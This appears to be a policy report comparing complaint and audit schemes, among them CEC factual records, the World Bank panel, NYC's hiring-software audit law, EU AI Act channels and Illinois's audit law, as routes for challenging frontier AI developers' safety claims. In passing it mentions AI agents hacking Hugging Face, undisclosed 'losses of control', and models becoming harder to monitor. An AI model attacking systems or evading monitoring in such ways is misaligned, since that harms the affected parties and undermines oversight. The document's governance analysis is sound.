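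According to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Tren Maya* (2022), the secretariat found in August 2022 that the submission did not meet all the criteria. The groups revised it, and in December the secretariat asked Mexico for a response. Mexico replied on time, in January 2023, that related proceedings were pending and asked the secretariat to end the case. The secretariat instead recommended a factual record in April, nine months after the original filing. At the end of July 2026, the commission's register still showed no vote.

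Construction continued in the meantime. Mexico News Daily's *Maya Train caused damage to 8 cenotes, environment minister tells Congress* reports that the minister admitted the work had affected eight caverns and cenotes along the section that includes the disputed stretch. Cenotes are natural sinkholes that supply most of the region's water. A factual record could not have stopped construction, but an early one might have drawn attention to the risk while the route could still be changed.

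Other submissions have waited almost as long. Slides from the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, *Submissions on Enforcement Matters*, list seven factual records that the secretariat had recommended and that were awaiting the council's instruction on 28 November 2025. They had waited about 22 months on average since the recommendation. Six concerned matters in Mexico, such as avocado farming and illegal logging, and the seventh concerned pollution from ships off Canada's Pacific coast.

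This kind of delay dates back to at least 2005, when Canada's representative was "not prepared to vote" on a submission about cars in Quebec, according to minutes from the Commission for Environmental Cooperation. Under the current rules, governments can delay an inquiry without arguing against it. The treaty requires instructions from two members to proceed, so if two stay silent, the submission remains open.

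### Refused and narrowed inquiries

The council has also refused inquiries outright, with the accused government voting against them. In December 2011 the Center for Biological Diversity, an American group, filed a submission accusing Canada of failing to protect polar bears. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *CEC Council votes against the development of a factual record* (2014) reports that Canada and Mexico voted against the recommended inquiry in June 2014, while the United States voted for it. A year later, according to the commission's *CEC Council votes against the preparation of a factual record* (2015), Canada and Mexico blocked a factual record in a case against Mexico over tourist resorts in the Gulf of California.

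An accused government's vote isn't always decisive. In January 2015 all three governments rejected a submission about ponds of mining waste in Alberta, more than four years after two environmental groups and three Canadians had filed it (Commission for Environmental Cooperation notice, 2015). The council published its reasons in each of these cases, so the people who had filed could criticise them, but the groups behind the Tren Maya submission have been given no reasons to challenge.

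The council can also limit an inquiry it approves. In 2021 it agreed to a factual record on City Park, a development in the Mexican city of León, more than 15 months after the secretariat recommended one. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Council Resolution 21-05* listed the articles of federal, state and municipal law that the record was to cover. Such a list can keep an inquiry focused, but it would also let a government leave out the articles it found most embarrassing.

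### What the reforms changed

The governments corrected one weakness when they wrote the USMCA. Under the 1994 agreement, a finished factual record stayed secret unless two council members voted to publish it, but now the secretariat publishes it unless two members object. The secretariat has also become punctual and met all its target deadlines in 2025. By the end of that year, it had published three factual records under the new treaty, on loggerhead turtles, a rare porpoise and the North Atlantic right whale. The right whale record contained no formal criticism, but it examined the United States, the largest of the three countries.

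A provision of the U.S. Code written for the 1994 agreement directs the United States to support, "to the greatest extent practicable", any factual record the secretariat considers warranted. The United States voted consistently with this provision on the polar bears but still joined the refusal over Alberta. Under a newer provision, a committee of federal agencies must review each factual record within 30 days and may request enforcement action against a country that is breaking its environmental obligations. Factual records therefore carry more weight now, which may also give an accused government a stronger reason to delay the vote.

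People still use the scheme, and the twelfth submission of the year, received on 9 November, set an annual record (Commission for Environmental Cooperation, 2026). On the same day the secretariat recommended a factual record on sewage in Tijuana, which a group from San Diego had requested in January. That recommendation now also needs two votes. When the governments reviewed the treaty's environment chapter in December 2025, the secretariat's presentation on submissions was scheduled for a session closed to the public, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025).

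The World Bank limited its Board's discretion over whether to investigate a complaint, while the North American governments kept theirs. The Bank's owners and managers have more influence later in the process, when a borrower can refuse a site visit and management writes the remedy. In both schemes, the unit that investigates cannot make anyone act on its findings.

### If OpenAI had faced an inspection panel

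The Bank's procedure would have put the Midas Project in a much better position. OpenAI would have had 21 business days to show that it had complied with its framework or admit that it had not. It could not have ended the matter by calling the wording ambiguous, because a panel would have had to decide what the framework required. The panel could then have read the results of the proxy evaluations and asked the Safety Advisory Group how it judged the model's autonomy.

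The Panel's resolution also usefully limits the standard to the Bank's policies, procedures and directives, excluding guidance and good-practice notes. A similar rule for developers would have excluded the safety report in which OpenAI explained its reading of its framework. A panel could still have consulted the report, but OpenAI could not have treated an explanation published with the model as part of the standard.

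The North American scheme would fit a different complaint, that California was failing to enforce SB 53. The Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Under similar rules, the Attorney General would have had 60 days to say whether proceedings were pending. But a pending case would have ended the inquiry, and if California's scheme had also included a council like the North American one, the state would have had a vote on whether to examine its own record.

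A counterpart to the Bank's Board is harder to find. The Board's members represent governments, many of which lend through the Bank and have good reason to want to know if managers break the rules. A developer's directors answer mainly to its owners, who may profit from an early release. A panel inside a developer could have excellent access and still depend on people who would rather not hear its findings. A public authority could take the Board's place, although a government that wanted its country to lead in AI might be reluctant to hear them too.

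Both schemes are also slow for AI. A dam or a railway takes years to build, and a loan can run for longer. Even if everyone had met their deadlines, an investigation requested when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February would not have started until late June. In July, agents using later models hacked Hugging Face.

The comparison is weakest on the question of who has been harmed. The Panel accepts complaints about future harm, so families can file before a reservoir floods their homes, and they can use a map to show that they will be affected. If a model might help someone release a dangerous pathogen, almost everyone alive could claim to be at risk, and no two people would have a stronger claim than any others. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex did not harm The Midas Project, which would have struggled to find two people it had harmed.

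The Panel also has to trace harm to the Bank's failure to follow its own rules. When an AI company skips a safeguard without consequences, there is no harm to trace. An "affected person" test would therefore tend to admit complaints about AI only after an accident, and even then the victims might not know which model or missing safeguard was responsible.

Environmental law has had to deal with victims that cannot complain, such as the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in fishing nets in Mexican waters. Fewer than ten are still alive. Four American groups filed the submission on their behalf, and in August 2025 the commission's secretariat published a factual record about Mexico's enforcement of its wildlife and fishing laws. The groups had to name the laws, supply the evidence and persuade two governments to allow the inquiry, but they did not have to show that they had been harmed themselves.

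## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, even if nobody requests an audit. They must also publish a summary of the result. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the city mostly waits for complaints before checking whether employers comply.

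### What employers have to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Its guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), defines a covered tool as one that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help with hiring or promotion and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

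The law covers screening as well as the final choice, so it can apply to software that ranks CVs before a recruiter reads them. It does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied. The job can be remote but must be linked to an office in the city.

An employer with a covered tool has three duties:

- It may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.
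- It must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days before it uses the tool, that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough for job applicants.

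Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law does not say whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advert. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial stake in either company, or have taken part in building or using the tool. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and employers hire their own. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and know how the software works but have no duties under the law.

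### The impact ratio

The audit compares how the tool treats people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

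Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 27 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 27%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American federal regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, so this software would pass.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although the employer might be violating anti-discrimination laws. A published audit can therefore give a federal regulator or a rejected applicant evidence for a case. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may consider it safer to risk the city's penalty than to publish a bad result.

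The ratio also depends on which applicants tell the employer their sex and race. Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected all 40, only 27 of 140 women advanced, and the true ratio for women was 0.64. If it advanced all 40, the women's selection rate was 48%, higher than the men's, and the men's ratio was 0.63. In either case the audit would report 0.9 for women and list the 40 people separately as unknown.

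Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this reasoning to real audits. They found that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all of these applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers concede is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

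### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The law can cover one employer and exempt another that leases the same software. Suppose one interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, while the other gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight. The law covers only the first, because the second does not give the score more weight than anything else. If neither publishes an audit, only the first has broken the law. An applicant could not tell from their websites which employer that was, because she cannot see how each one uses the scores. The law also gives her no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

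DCWP adopted its final rules after two drafts and two public hearings, according to its notice of adoption (2023). Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool.

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

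| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample consisted largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered sought-after internships, so it was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers also included employers from an earlier search for published audits, which probably made compliance look more common than it was.

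The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for their silence. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. Some might have had an audit done and withheld a bad result. Others might have sent notices by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to.

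Only 26 employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. If that is true, the law changed the company's behaviour without producing an audit, and this effect would not be reflected in a count of published audits.

Some evidence of breaches also comes from interviews for a companion study, in which several audit firms said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. The public had no list of the firms' clients to compare with the employers' websites.

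### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. The reports included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Many of these systems may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not measure non-compliance.

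Just over half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, but an audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits. Employers do publish some audits with poor results, although nobody can tell how many others they have withheld.

Some of the audits could not have detected bias in practice. Employers without enough real applicants may use test data, and DCWP sets no requirements for that data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool scores people. Audits can also pool data from several employers, and a company using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

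Some employers or auditors also overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and the city kept no public collection. The researchers archived the audits themselves. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law lets employers use a tool only if it has been audited within the past year.

An outsider who finds an audit can identify faults like these without access to the employer's systems. For instance, a rate that does not match the applicant numbers printed beside it would make a good substantiated finding. The law's main value to civil society may therefore be the documents it makes public, but only if the city acts on what people find in them.

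### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the system "ineffective".

DCWP had received very few complaints, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years.

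The auditors tested one possible reason by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. The vendor's post says 3 of 12 calls were routed correctly, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Still, a complaint from someone who had identified a breach and called the city would probably not have reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

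The auditors also rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had published the results. The auditors did not prove that all 17 were violations, but a few borderline cases cannot explain so large a difference. DCWP had not properly used its formal workbook for such reviews or its arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office.

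DCWP had taken the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, so outsiders had supplied the agency's leads even though they had no formal right to a review. But all 32 companies had published audits, so the review could not catch an employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law. Both firms benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement, but they agree on the main figures, and DCWP accepted most of the auditors' recommendations.

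### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better training and tracking, and more help from the technology office. It also said it would monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year and use interviews and software demonstrations.

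The agency declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported breaches. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, although it might review some of them. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence because the agency relies on complaints and could not be sure of receiving them.

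Sources disagree about whether DCWP could look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP's reply supports the Comptroller's reading, since the agency reportedly cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority.

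Those resources grew in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor planned to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September the agency announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October it proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also required a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

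The agency's largest case that year was against DoorDash, a food delivery company, which agreed in September to a $131.5 million settlement over alleged underpayment of its delivery workers. DoorDash must also support a platform through which workers can send details of their trips directly to the agency's analysts. Delivery workers know how far they went and what they received, so their evidence can expose a breach. A rejected job applicant has much less to report, and no comparable penalty under Local Law 144 is known.

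### Complaints about software nobody can see

A rejected applicant usually does not know whether software ranked her. If the employer has posted no notice, she has little reason to suspect a breach. Even a posted notice does not have to include the tool's "name and type", which DCWP's guide asks complainants to provide. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to disclose the tool's trade name, but it does not require a bias audit.

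An agency that waits for complaints opens few investigations when people do not know about breaches. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and neither has much reason to expect that anyone will check the work. Poor audits can therefore go undetected for years, and employers that publish nothing attract even less attention. Few complaints could also mean that few employers break the law. DCWP could have tested that explanation by studying the low number of complaints, but it declined to.

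Annual audits that frontier developers pay for could have the same weakness if nobody outside the company can get them checked. Developers also decide for themselves whether a rule applies, much as New York's employers do. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need extra safeguards because, on its reading of its own framework, they were required only for models with long-range autonomy, which it judged the model to lack. The Midas Project could at least challenge that decision, because OpenAI had published the framework and explained its reading. A New York employer that considers its software exempt does not have to tell anyone.

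Wright and colleagues propose reducing this discretion by having the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They and Gerchick's team also want a central public collection of audits. The law could also require employers to list there any tools they consider exempt and explain why, which would give outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

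## The European Union's alerts, complaints and researcher access

In New York, neither a rejected applicant nor the city's own agency can easily find out which software an employer uses. The European Commission can investigate AI models more easily, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from their developers and test the models itself. The EU's AI Act also provides several ways to report problems to the Commission. But only a panel of experts can use the one with a fixed deadline, and only those who build products on a model can use the complaints channel for breaches of the rules on models.

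### Models and systems

The right to complain depends on whether the problem lies in a model or in a system. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build on it. An AI system is a product that uses such a model. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex is a model, and a programming assistant that a software firm builds on it is a system.

Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties of model "providers", the companies that put models on the EU market. All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most of the safety claims in developers' frameworks and system cards concern such matters.

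The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July. According to the recitals in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), it widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same group of companies as the model's developer. The amendment also extends the Commission's supervision to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

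These changes let the public complain about more products, but not about models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published a few days after the amended text took effect, still reserves complaints about Articles 53 to 55 for "downstream providers", who build AI systems on someone else's model.

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | What the AI Office does |
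|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | A model's risks, or whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class | Decides within two weeks whether to act |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Those who build systems on a model | Breaches of the rules on models | Examines the complaint, with no stated deadline |
| General complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems only | Takes the complaint into account |
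| Whistleblower report | People professionally connected to a provider | Models and systems | Can put questions to the sender through an anonymous inbox |

### The scientific panel's qualified alert

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert on the second ground could expose a developer that had wrongly treated its model as one without systemic risk.

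An alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, which can include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative. The panel could therefore choose to include an outside group's test results.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Panel members can start work on an alert without waiting for the Commission to ask. Issuing one requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which would be 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection count as agreeing, so an alert might pass with fewer than 31 votes cast.

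The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks begin once it has that information. If it acts, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the case.

The Commission must decide by the deadline, but it does not have to investigate, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. The regulation does not expressly require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, even though the office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request to obtain documents from a provider.

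The panel can get access to some evidence that outsiders lack. A member who leads one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider if a third of the panel supports the request. The member must show that they cannot do the work without the documents and are not asking for more than necessary. If the office agrees, only that member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may see them.

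### Complaints from companies that build on a model

A downstream provider can complain about a model without a vote. It fills in a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and gives enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages supporting documents but does not require proof. It promises to examine the information and to tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible.

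These companies are well placed to notice some breaches. They have to deal with the consequences when a provider's technical documentation is missing or wrong, and they may notice when a safeguard stops working because they can run the same tests on a model every day. They are less likely to know whether the provider carried out its risk assessments properly. They also cannot build on an unreleased model, so this route is of little use for internal research models, one of which was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

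A company may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that complainants must give their names and that the Commission keeps the files for ten years after closing them. The accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself. This access is fair to the provider, but a small firm might decide that complaining is not worth the risk to its business.

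### What is left for civil society

Article 85 gives any person or organisation the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with the law. The text in RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* requires authorities to take complaints into account in their work but does not entitle the complainant to an investigation. The AI Office is the market surveillance authority for the AI systems it supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says public interest organisations can use the office's online form.

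The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints about AI systems but excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks. A consumer group could use the form to complain that a developer's chatbot does not identify itself as a machine, which the act has required since August 2026. The group could not use it to complain that the developer had failed to test the underlying model for biological weapons capability.

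In the EU, a complaint like the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards would fall outside the public form. The group could use the downstream channel only if it had built a product on the model. It could write to members of the scientific panel, but they would have no duty to reply. Even a sympathetic panel could not issue an alert over a breach of OpenAI's framework alone, because it would have to suspect a concrete risk to the EU.

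Civil society has a few indirect routes. A nonprofit that had built its own chatbot on a model might qualify as a downstream provider, since the Commission's guidance does not restrict the complaint channel to commercial firms. An organisation could also persuade a company to file a complaint based on the organisation's research. The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence from outside groups if at least three members want one and the chair asks the secretariat to arrange it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a group that gave evidence could see whether the conclusions reflected it.

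Insiders can report concerns more easily than outsiders. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports about a model from people "professionally connected" to its provider, which might include contracted outside assessors as well as employees. California's law similarly favours insiders.

### What the Commission can do once it acts

Under Article 91, the Commission can start by asking a provider for its documentation and anything else needed to show compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

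If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel. If it appoints a panel member, it must check that the appointment would not compromise the member's existing work for the panel. For example, someone who helped write an alert might be too committed to its conclusion to test the model with an open mind.

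The Commission can then fine the provider, require it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the market. According to PPC Land, fines for most breaches of the act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

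These powers would suit a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy was unclear, the Commission's experts could have tested the model themselves. They might not have been able to settle what OpenAI's framework required, but the AI Act requires providers to manage systemic risks however they word their own rules.

Staffing is likely to be the limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people as the powers were about to take effect, far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought audits of advanced AI might require. The Commission can hire outside experts for particular evaluations. The July amendment's recitals call for enough permanent technical staff but do not give a number.

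### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm dealt with the AI Office on behalf of model providers.

The first of two sets of requests concerned safety: how providers protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them and how providers monitor them after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests had gone to leading developers. It adds that the requests came only weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI companies.

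The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone could have compiled a list of the missing summaries. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary, so a missing one gives a regulator much better reason to ask questions than a missing audit does in New York.

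It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled these "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq does not extend this exception to models. Either way, the Commission can evaluate a model if it does not get the information it needs, so refusing might only lead to a closer examination.

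In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers on the number of incidents could be especially revealing, given California's allegation that OpenAI had disclosed only some of its losses of control.

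The Commission can ask such questions without an alert or a complaint, and it is unclear whether either played a part. The AI Office handles complaints confidentially, and the regulation on the panel does not expressly require it to publish alerts. This secrecy makes the channels hard to evaluate, and even an absence of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody had used them.

Some civil society groups have turned to open letters instead. Uuk describes one in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the act fully. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the EU should learn to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties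 depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk is sympathetic to such demands and works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute also asked for better protection for people who bring information to the Commission in cases about AI systems. The need would be at least as great in cases about models, because a complainant's main product may depend on the accused company.

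### Platforms and access to data

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers outsiders more than the AI Act does. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to platform data, Article 53 provides for complaints and Article 37 requires annual independent audits. The data access rules fill the largest gap in the AI Act, under which people can submit evidence through complaint channels but get no help obtaining it.

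Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Latvian than in English. She can open an account and send it 200 such requests in each language, although the developer's terms of use may forbid this. Some researchers want legal protection for this kind of testing. If the chatbot answers 40 of the Latvian requests and 4 of the English ones, she has a substantiated finding. But she can't tell how many real users have obtained dangerous answers, because that information is in the developer's logs. A right of access like the one for platforms would let her request that information before she complained.

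Such access would carry risks, because logs contain private conversations and examples of successful attacks could help other attackers. A developer could provide counts by language without revealing any conversations, which would be enough for this study. A study of how people got round the safeguards would need the text itself, which makes the case for vetting much stronger.

The Commission has already used the platform law in a case involving AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026 over the platform's AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images of people, and possibly child sexual abuse material, appeared on the platform. People could document the harm without privileged access to X's data because the images were public, but a flaw in a model's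 biological safeguards might leave no public evidence.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has itself banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A group that found a similar fault in an AI tool built into a large platform should therefore be able to use the AI Office's public complaint form. The right to complain is strongest in cases like this, where a system has visibly done something illegal.

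### Does the panel filter complaints or shut them out?

Putting experts between the public and the Commission has several advantages. The panel's members must not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. They can distinguish a serious weakness from a screenshot that only looks alarming, which most officials could not do without help. A company that wanted to harass a rival would have to persuade a majority of them. Members must also keep confidential information secret, so they can examine a dangerous flaw without making public how to exploit it.

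This kind of filter could also make the Commission take a warning more seriously. If a majority of the Commission's own experts warned of a concrete risk, the AI Office would find it much harder to defend closing the alert, provided the public heard about it.

Outsiders have no right to put a finding before the panel. The panel does not have to read what they send or explain why it has taken no action. In this respect the EU offers less than Argentina, where every organisation that proposes an audit gets a written reply, or the United Kingdom, where Ofcom has at least published criteria for groups that want to make a super-complaint.

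The panel also depends heavily on the Commission, which it is supposed to alert. The Commission appoints the panel's members, chair and vice-chair, although the panel recommends candidates for the top two posts, and Commission staff provide the secretariat. Members receive fees for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides none for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. An expert with a full-time job elsewhere would have to document the risk unpaid and then persuade half of her colleagues to support the alert.

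The panel may still listen to outsiders. Its chair and vice-chair met the act's Advisory Forum in November to discuss how the two bodies could work together, according to Uuk. One of the forum's two new co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group. Such contacts may bring good evidence to the panel's attention, but they favour organisations already represented in Brussels over researchers unknown there.

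The panel therefore seems to be a sound filter for the evidence that reaches it, but it is inaccessible to anyone who cannot interest its members. It could accept public submissions without losing its expertise, by rejecting weak ones with a short explanation and still voting on every alert. This would take up members' time, and they would probably need to be paid for it. For now, a group with good evidence about a model depends on an expert, a downstream company or the Commission to take it up.

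## The audit laws of Illinois and California

A law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the two comparable state laws, in California and New York, do not require this. In September California enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Outsiders can use the new laws to report a dangerous incident or a dishonest auditor, but not to get a safety claim audited.

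### An audit added to California's rules

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copies SB 53, the California law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking. The Illinois act places its main duties on the same companies as SB 53 because it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Illinois also requires the risk summaries that accompany new models to be machine-readable, which should help outsiders compare claims across companies.

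California had considered an audit requirement first. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, an early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law. They also dropped audit requirements from three other bills, one on health care software and two on companion chatbots.

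Illinois kept the requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The act limits the audit to its section on frameworks. This section also contains the rules on reports that accompany new models and on regular summaries of risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act's obligations in general.

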